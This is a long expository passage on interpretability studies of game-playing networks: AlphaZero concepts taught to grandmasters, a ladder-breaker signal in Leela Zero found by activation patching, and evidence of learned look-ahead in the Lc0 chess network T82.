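Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four of the world's strongest players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. The players spent two hours on puzzles without help, then an hour studying AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, then two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Each round had about four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written comments did not give a wrong reason for it.

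| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The grandmaster moved it to e3 at once, which is the natural move and saves time. But the pawn on h6 weakens the black king's position, which lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop six moves after the retreat and come out better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. AlphaZero's search found this continuation, and the player who studied it went from solving none of the concept's four puzzles to solving two.

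Together the four players improved from 25% to 47%. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because results this mixed imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

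No comparison group studied unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned only to expect quiet, counterintuitive moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues accept that this may have contributed but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. Although the researchers divided the puzzles at random, the second set may have been easier by chance. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style well from analysing its games for the earlier study.

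## How a Go network detects a ladder breaker

A probe can find a concept that a network never uses, so researchers have to change the activations to learn what the output depends on. Du (2023) did this with ladders in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, to find out whether a network trained to imitate a search has to search internally.

Du chose Leela Zero over the stronger KataGo because KataGo's inputs already include whether a ladder works. Du used the most capable version of Leela Zero, which has 40 residual blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters. Its 18 input grids show the two players' stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is, but nothing about ladders or liberties.

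A channel holds 361 numbers, one for each point of the board. A residual block passes its input through two convolutional layers and adds the result to that input, so information mostly stays in the same channel and at the same point from block to block. Du checked this with a version of the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues later adapted to chess. The best moves already stood out around block 10, although the full output didn't resemble the final policy until after block 30.

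Reading the weights also let Du predict the network's behaviour. The network keeps information about passing along the top edge of the board, but activations on the third row from the bottom also affect the score for passing. Du therefore expected attractive moves on that row to make passing more likely. Passing was two to three times as likely on such a board as on rotated and reflected versions of it. This gives some reason to trust the same approach on ladders.

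### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 pairs of positions with a ladder already under way. One board in each pair has a breaker, always a single stone, and the other doesn't. The ladder's starting point, its length so far and the breaker's position vary between pairs. Black is always the attacker and to move.

The natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to continuing the ladder averaged −0.925 (39.7%) without a breaker and −3.375 (3.4%) with one, so the breaker makes the move about 12 times less likely. The two boards that xela used to test Leela Zero also differed in three corners, so Du's pairs are better evidence that the network responds to the breaker itself.

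In the patching experiments, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and replaced some activations with their values from the board that has one. With L for the log probability of the ladder move, the effect of a patch is

effect = (L(patched) − L(no breaker)) / (L(breaker) − L(no breaker))

A patch that changes nothing scores 0%, and one that lowers the move's probability as much as a real breaker scores 100%. Suppose a patch lowers the average log probability from −0.925 to −2.15. The numerator is −1.225 and the denominator is −2.45, so the effect is 50%. The probability drops from 39.7% to 11.6%, which is well over half the way to 3.4%, because the effect is measured on a logarithmic scale.

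The effects of separate patches need not add up to 100%. A commenter on Du's post pointed out that some could be negative, in which case the positive ones would total more than 100%. Du did find a few late blocks that counteract the rest by making the network less confident in the ladder move when there is no breaker.

### Channel 118

Du patched each of the 256 channels separately and found that 104 had an effect below 1%, which showed that much of the network has little to do with breakers. Du then used path patching, which changes only what one block passes along a particular route. Blocks before block 10 had almost no direct effect on the output, but the first five had a very large effect through later blocks.

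One channel accounts for most of that effect. Patching channel 118 in blocks 0 to 4 (Du calls the blocks layers and counts from zero) had an effect of 79.9%. For the averages above, this would lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. Channel 244 had the next largest effect, 15.7%, which would lower the probability only to about 27%. The patch to channel 118 changes 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce.

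In the patched run, the board still has no breaker, and other channels that record both players' stones through the whole network still show an empty path. The policy lowers the ladder move's probability anyway, so the later blocks apparently rely much more on channel 118 than on rechecking the path. However, Du's metric covers patches in only one direction. It shows that the breaker signal is nearly enough to make the network reject the ladder, but not whether the network could still detect a real breaker without channel 118.

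After this bottleneck, the computation spreads out again. To map the full ladder circuit, researchers would have to choose among 10,240 combinations of block and channel. For the largest circuit they had traced before, in the language model GPT-2, they chose among 156 components. Du judged a full map impractical and doubted that it would be very informative.

The computation that produces the signal is also spread across many channels. Du identified 154 block-and-channel combinations that help form the signal: 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Patching through these alone had an effect of 31.5%, about two fifths of the 79.9% that channel 118 carries. Du has therefore located the breaker signal but only partly explained how the network computes it.

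The description above covers only ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Convolutional networks have no built-in ability to recognize a rotated ladder as a ladder. Leela Zero has learned a separate mechanism for each of the four directions, and its accuracy is similar in all of them. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found that the other three directions each appear to have an indicator like channel 118, at a similarly early stage.

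### How far information can travel

Information moves at most one point per convolutional layer, so it moves at most two points per residual block. If d is the larger of the row and column distances between two points, information from one cannot reach the other until about d/2 blocks have run.

In Du's example position, information from the breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the point where Black would continue the ladder. Channel 118 differs drastically between the two boards by block 4 (the fifth block, since they are numbered from 0), so the signal appears almost as soon as the architecture allows.

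This kind of arithmetic can overstate or understate a network's actual reach. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a paper on networks that label sequences, cites a 2016 finding by Luo and colleagues that networks tend to use less than their full reach. It also describes networks that get information from beyond their nominal reach because a normalisation step pools over the whole sequence. Leela Zero has no pooling layers, and its normalisation uses fixed constants during play, so the limit is strict inside its blocks. The last layer of the policy head could in principle combine information from distant points, but Du found that it does little more than copy each point's score to the output. In KataGo, global pooling would let some information bypass the limit.

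The same limit explains part of what xela found in smaller Leela Zero networks. The breaker was 12 rows from the ladder move, and a five-block network carries information only 11 points, so the policies of the two smallest networks could hardly have responded to that stone. The networks with 6 to 20 blocks had enough layers to cover the distance but did no better, so a network also has to learn to use its layers.

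### A check along the diagonal

Following the chase at one layer per move takes about four times as many layers as scanning the diagonal. For a breaker eight points away, following the chase would take about 16 blocks and scanning the diagonal would take four. Channel 118 carries the ladder-breaker signal after five blocks.

Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and does not search internally. The most likely heuristic is that early blocks check whether a defending stone stands on the ladder's diagonal path, and later blocks use the result if there is a ladder. Du did not work out the rule in detail, so this is an inference from the timing and the behavior of channel 118.

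The signal's speed alone doesn't show whether the network is checking the diagonal for stones or simulating the chase. A ladder repeats itself one point further along every four moves, so a layer that passes the signal one point along the diagonal could be simulating four moves at once. Another of Du's tests makes this unlikely. Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder. The policy changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 stayed almost the same. That is the expected result of a check for stones along the diagonal, which had not changed, but not of a simulation, since there was no longer a chase to simulate.

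Du also found several channels whose plotted activations looked as if the network were playing out the ladder. Patching showed that they had no causal role in the decision. A researcher with only plots or probes might easily have taken these channels as evidence of simulation.

Du used only two lengths for the part of the ladder already on the board, because the network judged ladders much less accurately when that part was shorter or longer. A program that plays out the remaining moves should do better on longer ladders, since fewer moves remain. Du suggests that the network saw few long ladders in training because players almost never play them out in real games. The network may be failing to recognise that a ladder is under way rather than failing to detect the breaker, but either explanation suggests that it relies on learned shapes.

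In *On identifying ladder breakers*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player recommends a similar shortcut to people who struggle to picture every stone of the ladder. They can follow a diagonal until they are near the possible breaker, then work out exactly where the stones would fall and read on from there. This final step matters because a stone beside the path may or may not break the ladder. Du's experiments don't show whether Leela Zero has an equivalent of this step.

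Channel 118 thus carries information about how a line will end without representing the moves that lead there, so it is not an example of look-ahead. A probe could therefore predict the outcome of a ladder from Leela Zero's activations even though nothing in the network had played it out. To show look-ahead, researchers have to find representations of the intermediate moves and show that the network's choice of move depends on them.

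Ladders suit such a shortcut unusually well because the moves are forced and the path is a straight line. A fight in which each side has several good replies has no single path to check, and a chess combination can change direction with every capture, so the ladder result provides little evidence about how a network handles either.

### Beyond simple ladders

All of Du's positions are artificial, with one stone as the breaker. In real games, a ladder may run into a group of stones, pass close to several that matter only in combination, or meet a breaker that the attacker can remove with a threat elsewhere. The positions also test only the attacker's decision to continue, not the defender's decision to run. Du measured only the policy output, so the experiments do not show whether the value network uses the same signal. Other Leela Zero networks may also work differently.

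In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two ten-block networks trained on a million games between strong human players. One has only convolutional blocks, and the other has three transformer blocks among its ten. After training, they froze both networks and trained an extra output head on each to predict whether the defender escapes from a ladder. The ladders came from human games, and the defender escaped half of them.

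On 166,500 test ladders, the head was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one. Guessing every time would score 50%, but Ju and colleagues also counted uncertain answers as wrong, so the lower figure may understate how much information the convolutional network holds. They attribute the difference to the transformer's ability to combine information from the whole board. Limited reach cannot fully explain it, because ten convolutional blocks carry information 20 points and crossing the board takes only 18. Du's network detected simple breakers within five blocks, but it had four times as many blocks, was trained on search results, and was tested on much tidier positions.

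Ju and colleagues also show how strongly one attention head in the mixed network links a possible escape move to every other point. The strongest links go to the three stones in danger and to the distant stone they would eventually reach. Such a direct link would be consistent with a geometric shortcut, but this is a single example, and they did not test whether the network's choice depends on the link.

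Some earlier evidence agrees with Du's timing. Tomlin and colleagues could read simple board patterns, including ladders, from early layers, and their probes for these patterns had average scores of 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks a value network's output down into contributions from small groups of stones, but does not test whether the network anticipates moves. None of these studies patches a breaker signal, so they don't test whether Du's causal finding about channel 118 holds in other networks.

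## Interventions on future-move squares in a chess network

A chess combination, unlike a ladder, has few enough intermediate moves for a researcher to interfere with them one at a time. T82 suits this kind of experiment because it keeps separate activations for each square, and its final score for a move depends only on the two squares the move connects. Jenner and colleagues guessed that T82's earlier layers also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them. They tested whether changing that information changes T82's choice of current move.

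The running example is a knight sacrifice on g6, in which the h7 pawn captures the knight and the rook then mates on h4. If T82 looks ahead, its activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's arrival before the knight has moved, and the probability of the knight move should depend on that information.

### Puzzles that a small network fails

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from human games. In each one, a single move keeps the player's advantage, and the database lists a principal variation of at least three moves. The first experiments on such puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects. Jenner suspects that many of the puzzles were easy to solve by pattern matching.

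The researchers therefore kept only puzzles that a much smaller network fails to solve. This network, Little Demon 2, is a convolutional Lc0 network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as T82. They kept a puzzle only if Little Demon 2 gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and T82 gave each of them at least 50%. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's first reply at least 50%, because the third move would be unpredictable if the opponent had several good replies.

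Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that T82 solves because, when it fails, it may be following any of many wrong lines, and they would not know which squares to examine. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, passed all the tests. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them after seeing the experimental results.

None of these tests checks whether T82 represents future moves, so the filter could not have produced the later results by itself. But it does mean that the averages describe only positions where T82 does better than a very small network. In comments on Jenner and colleagues' post about the work, Jenner adds that the same mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. Much of Lc0's strength comes from making good decisions in ordinary positions, which these experiments leave out.

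The filter also selects for sacrifices. The first two moves land on the same square in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Little Demon 2 probably handles moves that lose a piece at once poorly, so these puzzles pass the filter more often. In every experiment, the effects are larger in the 83% than in the remaining 17%, so the overall averages mostly describe sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't know why the effects differ. T82 may process sacrifices differently, or the components they found may specialise in them.

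### Altering the board

To find an altered board for patching, the researchers tried every way of adding a pawn of either colour, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square, one change at a time. A typical position gave a few hundred legal candidates.

They kept a candidate only if it lowered T82's probability for the original best move below 10%. It also could not lower Little Demon 2's log odds for that move by more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. A larger fall often meant the change had an obvious effect, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the first move lands. They also rejected changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these tend to offer a different, even stronger move, such as capturing a queen. Of the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least.

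In the example, the altered square is h6, which must be empty in the original position for the rook on h4 to give check along the h-file. Occupying it blocks the check and ruins the sacrifice. The knight can still go to g6 and the pawn can still capture it, so the change would have little effect on a network that evaluates the first move by its immediate surroundings.

This procedure guarantees that patching will have a large effect somewhere, because T82 chooses different moves on the two boards. It probably also favours alterations that spoil the third move rather than the first, since those are harder for a small network to detect. The experiment can still fail to support the researchers' hypothesis, because the relevant information might be spread thinly over the board or stored on the king's square or the rook's starting square.

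### Patching the third move's square

Jenner and colleagues patched each square in each layer, one at a time, and measured how much the log odds of the correct move fell.

The square with the largest effect depends on the layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, h6 in the example, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers it is g6, because the policy head uses that square's activations to score the knight move. The architecture explains both results. But h4 becomes important in the middle layers, which the architecture does not require.

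Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88, with a margin of error of 0.04. This would lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because the 61 remaining squares include those around the king, and the largest of 61 effects will be high partly by chance.

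Replacing all 64 squares in one layer would produce T82's output for the altered board. The correct move's log odds would then fall by at least 2.2, since it starts at 50% or more and ends below 10%. A single square therefore often accounts for a substantial part of the difference. But a fall of 1.88 doesn't always change T82's choice of move, since a move that started at 90% would still have about 58%.

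In the example, h4 is empty on both boards, so its input is the same. Its activations can differ by layer 10 only because earlier layers have moved information there from h6, directly or through other squares. The patch gives h4 the activations from the board where something blocks the check, while h6 still encodes that it is empty. If the knight move's probability then falls sharply, later layers must depend on h4's activations and not only on information taken directly from h6.

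The patch does not show whether the information on h4 represents a rook arriving there and giving mate, or only a clear line from h4 to the king. A network that had learned the sacrifice as a pattern would also need information about the clear line.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the value network, measuring the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the correct move. The results were similar, as one would expect from the shared layers.

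### The missing second move

After the knight's move, Black's capture opens the file for the rook to deliver mate. If T82 follows the line, it should take the capture into account, but Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the square of this second move.

In the example, the two effects are inseparable because the pawn captures on g6, where the knight has just landed. In the 17% of puzzles where the second move lands elsewhere, its square is one of the 61 others, where the effects are small. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later divided the puzzles into finer groups and found none in which a separate second-move square had a significant direct effect. Probes could still extract some information about the second move from the same network.

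Jenner and colleagues suggest two explanations. The reply may be too obvious to need much computation, since their filter requires even Little Demon 2 to find it. Hiding the opponent's best reply may also not lower the network's rating of the first move. If T82 failed to compute Black's strongest defence, it should rate the sacrifice at least as highly as before.

Another possible explanation is that patching can only detect information that differs between the two boards. With h6 occupied, Black's pawn can still capture on g6, so any activations that represent the capture might be nearly identical in both runs. Swapping them would then change almost nothing, even if T82 relied on them heavily. Testing this would require altered boards that change Black's reply but leave the rest of the combination the same.

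T82 may represent the opponent's moves, but this has not been tested. Jenner mentions an attention head that seems to focus on the opponent's likely moves, but the researchers left it out of the paper because they had only looked at individual examples.

### A single attention weight

Information stored on h4 can affect the knight move's score only if attention heads carry it to g6 or the knight's starting square. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of T82's 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12, both counted from zero) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

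Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of a receiving and a sending square. In L12H12, the weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square is often large. It was the largest of all 4,096 weights in 29.8% of the puzzles, compared with about 0.02% if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares.

They then set this one weight to zero and left everything else unchanged. The 360 heads compute about 1.5 million such weights in each forward pass. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

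In the example, the intervention stops g6 from receiving information from h4 through L12H12. The activations on h4 are unchanged, and other heads can still use them. The timing agrees with the patching results, in which the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target matters most after layer 12.

Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning that it carries information about a later move to the square where T82 scores an earlier move. The phrase is figurative, because the whole forward pass concerns a single position.

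In most of the puzzles, removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. Other heads may carry the same information, or T82 may not need it in those positions. The result also does not hold when the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, removing the other 4,095 weights lowered the log odds more than removing the one between the two target squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different, less important function there.

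*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that patching head L12H12 reduced the log odds by 0.73 on average when the first two moves shared a square and the third landed elsewhere, and by less in the other groups. This is good evidence that information flows from the third move to the first in many sacrifices, but not that T82 uses one general route for all combinations.

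### What a rook would do on h4

To make use of the fact that a rook can reach h4, T82 must also compute what the rook would do there. Some of its attention heads seem suited to this. In a "knight head", information moves mainly between squares a knight's move apart, whether or not a knight stands on any of them. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention patterns in randomly chosen positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

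Such heads are unsurprising, because T82's input already lists, for each square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The network therefore does not have to learn the board's geometry. The heads are also useful for simpler tasks than look-ahead, such as finding which pieces are under attack now. The researchers wanted to know whether T82 also uses them to work out the consequences of a future move.

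For each puzzle, the researchers blocked information from flowing out of the third move's target square through the heads that match the piece making that move. In the example, these are the rook heads, and the square is h4. The king's square, h8, could then no longer receive information from h4 through a rook head, so T82 should have trouble detecting that a rook on h4 gives check. The researchers left only the connection between h4 and the rook's starting square, d4, so that T82 could still detect that the rook can move to h4, but not what happens next.

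The knight sacrifice illustrates the method but was not part of this experiment, because it ends in mate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that there would be something left to work out after the third.

In 60% of these longer puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did blocking a random square in the matching heads. The drop therefore depended on both the right square and the right kind of movement, which is hard to explain as general disruption.

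The 60% is not directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because for a rook move this intervention removes about 1,800 weights (29 heads with 63 receiving squares each), while the earlier one removed a single weight. This intervention also does not show which consequences T82 computes. Blocking the rook heads might hide a check, an attack on the queen, or the fact that the rook protects another piece.

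Jenner considers the results on attention heads the best evidence that T82's mechanism is somewhat general, because the same heads are involved in a wide range of positions. Shared heads would be less necessary if T82 had stored each combination as a separate pattern. However, a large set of stored patterns could also share components that compute how a rook moves, so the shared heads don't show how general the whole mechanism is.

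### Predicting the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's square holds important information, but not whether a simple calculation can identify the move. The researchers first considered training probes to predict the whole future board. This was difficult because a simple probe's success depends heavily on how the researcher describes the board, and because a position may have several plausible futures. They decided to predict only the third move, and based their probe on how L12H12 computes its attention weights.

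The probe receives the target square of the first move, t₁, which comes from T82's own output. It then gives every square y a probability of being the target of the third move, t₃:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h(y)) · (V h(t₁)) + c]

Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations for square y after a given layer. U and V are learned matrices that each reduce such a list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned bias. The dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds up the results, giving one score per square. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, as the policy network does with its move scores. The probe is called bilinear because its score multiplies the activations of two squares.

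Suppose, to simplify, that U and V produced only two numbers each and c were zero. If V turned the activations for g6 into (1, 2) and U turned those for h4 into (3, 2), the score for h4 would be 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. If one other square scored 2 and the remaining 62 scored 0, the probe would give h4 a probability of about 94%.

A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, predicts the starting square of the third move from its target. In the example, it should find d4 from h4. It received the correct targets during training, but in testing it used the target predicted by the first probe.

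Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy for the third move's target mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of T82 with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even the random network preserves some useful information about the board. The much higher accuracy on the trained network shows that the probe relies on computation that T82 learned.

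The high accuracy also depends on the choice of puzzles. T82 solves all of them, and the opponent's reply is nearly always predictable, so there is usually one definite third move for the probe to predict. No probe could do as well in a quiet position with many reasonable continuations.

A random network is also a weak control because, unlike T82, it has not learned to represent checks, undefended pieces or escape squares. A probe on T82 might combine such features to guess a natural follow-up to the knight move, even if T82 had not chosen one itself. In Filan's podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions show that the information matters, but connecting it with future moves requires more interpretation.

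A stronger test would use the probe to change which future move T82 represents. Jenner told Filan that removing the direction found by the probe often harms T82's play, but random changes to the activations can do just as much harm. The researchers have no result in which adding a direction from the probe makes T82 choose a specific different move. The probe therefore shows that the third move is easy to extract, but the causal evidence comes from the other experiments.

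### Effect sizes and limits

Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur but do not occur consistently. A very small intervention can lower the probability of the best move from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but in other puzzles, even after all the filtering, the interventions have essentially no effect. The average of 1.88 includes both kinds of puzzle. Jenner looked at some of the failures and usually found a plausible reason, but conceded that explaining them away one by one might not convince readers.

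T82 may be looking ahead even when an intervention has no effect. Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always happens, because a network probably has difficulty switching off part of its machinery completely. In easy positions, rules of thumb may already give the right answer, so disrupting the look-ahead would change little. This is hard to test by intervening and measuring only the final choice of move.

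Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three kinds of experiment on 8,648 puzzles that T82 gets wrong even though one of its middle layers has the solution. They found similar patterns, but the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The results therefore don't depend on choosing puzzles that T82 solves, but the new set also consists mostly of sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they studied difficult positions and that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. They also note that they followed only the correct line in each puzzle, so they do not show that T82 compares alternatives, as an internal search would. Jenner told Filan about an informal trial on a few positions with two winning first moves, in which T82's evaluation stayed high unless the researchers interfered with both moves. They never turned the trial into a systematic experiment, but later work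 examines alternatives and longer lines more closely.

Above all, the researchers cannot describe the algorithm. They have found a square that matters, a head that carries information from it and other heads that seem to compute the consequences of moves, but not how T82 picks the rook's move to h4. It might start from the mating move and look for a way to prepare it, or start from the knight move and look for a good follow-up. Jenner was surprised that finding evidence of look-ahead did not require understanding much of the network.

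In the first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof" of learned look-ahead, and in the final version they called them "clear evidence". Both phrases concern whether look-ahead occurs at all. The experiments support the claim that it does much better than any claim about how often it decides a move.

Jenner considers the work only mildly useful for AI safety. A general method for detecting and locating plans inside an AI system could help researchers who worry about systems that pursue harmful goals over many steps. A commenter on Jenner's post hoped that such methods might reveal which future actions an AI's current behaviour is meant to prepare. Jenner replied that this is unusually easy in chess because states and moves are precisely defined and stronger engines can supply the correct line, so researchers know what to look for. For a system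 acting in the real world, they may not have a single example where they know why it acted as it did. Even for Lc0, Jenner says, the results could not show whether the network is trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning.

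## Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle and looked for its third move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz applies their methods to the same retrained version of T82 and also looks for the fifth and seventh moves and for lines that T82 might have played instead.

### Labelling the lines

T82 responds differently when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. A long line can contain several such captures or none, so averaging over all lines would hide the differences. Cruz therefore gives each puzzle a label with one digit per move. Each digit identifies the square where that move lands, with squares numbered from 1 in the order they first appear.

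The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6, and the rook lands on h4. The label is 123 when a rook checks on e8, the king moves to h7, and the queen checks on h5. A longer version of the Greek gift is labeled 11223. White's bishop captures on h7 and the king takes it, White's knight checks on g5 and a bishop takes it, and White's queen checks on h5. When a digit repeats on consecutive moves, the second move captures the piece that just moved.

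The labels don't depend on the squares the pieces start from. To check this choice, Cruz split the 112 puzzles by starting squares, and the patching results hardly changed.

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. The seven-move set has 2,200 puzzles. Few puzzles are that long, so Cruz loosened the filter. The weaker network could give the first move a probability of up to 20% and no longer had to find the opponent's reply. T82 still had to give each of the first three moves at least 50%, but the filter had no minimum for the last four. T82 may therefore predict a different continuation in some of these puzzles, which would make its look-ahead seem shorter than it is.

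### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz trained probes on puzzles labelled 1123456, which begin with a capture and then use a new square for every move. The probes were most accurate for the third move, less accurate for the fifth, and least accurate for the seventh, where they did only slightly better than probes trained on a network with random weights. Accuracy rose through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one, probably because the output heads mainly need information about the immediate move.

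In puzzles labelled 12345, the probes predicted both sides' moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. The opponent's fourth move was harder to predict than the player's fifth. This is strange if T82 computes the line one move at a time, since it would need the fourth move to find the fifth. Cruz suggests that T82 represents the opponent's moves less directly. Alternatively, the fifth move may often carry out a threat that works against several replies, so T82 can choose it without predicting which reply the opponent will play.

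Patching showed that the square of the fifth move matters a great deal in some types of puzzle and hardly at all in others. The size of the effect mostly depended on how the move relates to the two before it:

| The player's future move | Third move | Fifth move | Effect of patching its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the capture of the player's last-moved piece and lands elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
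| Lands on a different square from the two moves before it | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| Captures the piece the opponent has just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The effects for the seventh move were small in most groups, and Cruz concludes that this is near the limit of T82's look-ahead. Recaptures again had the weakest effect, but the other two types had about equal effects.

Recaptures may have a weak effect because one square holds information about both the opponent's move and the player's answer. Patching that square hides both, which could leave T82's rating of the first move almost unchanged. The result also depends on where the altered board breaks the line. If the alteration already spoils the third move, the fifth move's square may hold nearly the same information on both boards, and patching can only detect information that differs between them.

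### Several heads for different lines

Jenner and colleagues found that the attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first's. It also carries information from the squares of later moves. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to those of the first and third. In 1123456 puzzles, it also carries a little from the seventh to the first. Cruz proposes that L12H12 responds to a local pattern in which the player moves a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's next move lands on a different square. The pattern can cover moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and if it occurs more than once, the later occurrence often takes precedence.

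Some puzzle groups don't fit the proposed rule. In 12334 puzzles, the pattern covers moves 3 to 5, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square, but it carries information from the third move's square to the first's. In 12344 puzzles, L12H12's role is unclear. Cruz analysed every group with at least 50 puzzles, which reduces the risk of picking only favourable cases. However, the rule comes from the same results it explains, so it still needs testing on new puzzles.

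L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters mainly in longer lines. Like L12H12, it carries information from the third move's square to the first's, but T82 relies on it more when the fifth move returns to the first move's square, as in 11231 puzzles. L13H3 has a similar but weaker role in puzzles such as 11223 and 11233. L11H10 and L11H13 affect the output in some puzzles where several moves land on the same square, but they carry little information between the squares of the line.

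L12H12 also has a larger effect in lines that end in mate, while L12H17 has a larger effect in other lines. T82 may have separate mechanisms for the two, as Cruz suggests. But mating lines may also be simpler to evaluate, because mate settles the game. In other lines, T82 also has to evaluate the resulting position, which might involve more heads.

In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head has little effect. But in 123 puzzles, patching the third move's square has a moderate effect, so the information on that square must reach the output, possibly through many heads at once.

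These results also bear on whether T82 works backwards along a line. In a search, the result of the fifth move would first affect the rating of the third move, and then the rating of the first. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square to the third move's square, and L13H3, one layer later, carries information from the third move's square to the first's. Together, the two heads could pass information about the fifth move back to the first through the third, but Cruz did not test whether the second step depends on the first. L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's, which would bypass the third.

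### Two candidate first moves

An internal search would have to examine more than one line. To test whether T82 does this, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each line, T82 also had to give at least 70% to a single reply and at least 70% to a single third move. One of the lines had to be the listed solution, which could not end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions. The patching results cover 267 puzzles in four groups of 36 to 111.

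A Lichess puzzle has only one winning move, so the alternative is usually worse than the solution, even though T82 gives the two moves roughly equal probabilities. Those probabilities still differed noticeably in half to two thirds of the puzzles.

Cruz used altered boards that made both first moves less attractive but kept them legal. Patching the square of the alternative first move consistently raised the odds of the solution, and vice versa. This is expected because the policy head uses those squares directly to score the two moves. More interestingly, patching the square of the alternative's *third* move often raised the odds of the solution's *first* move, and vice versa. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line.

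Call the solution A and the alternative B. After the patch, the square of B's third move holds information from a board where B fails. If T82 weighs both lines, it should therefore rate B lower and favor A more.

But A's odds can rise even if the network never compares the two lines. Suppose T82 gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10% together, and the patch lowers B's score by 1 before T82 converts scores into probabilities. B's probability then falls to about 23%, and A's rises to about 63%, because the probabilities must add up to one. A's log odds rise by 0.73 even though its own score has not changed. The experiment therefore shows that information about B's third move supports B's first move, but not that T82 compares where the two lines lead.

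Two competing tactical motifs would produce the same result. If the patch hides that B's third move is possible, B's motif no longer fits, so B's score falls and A's probability rises. Measuring the scores before they are converted into probabilities would be more informative, because a rise in A's own score after patching B's third move would be evidence that the lines interact.

L12H12 shows little sign of such an interaction. When both lines contain the pattern it responds to most, it carries information from the third move's square to the first's within each line, but not noticeably between the lines. This suggests that T82 processes the lines in parallel and that they may compete only at the output. Lin and colleagues also find largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves in BT4.

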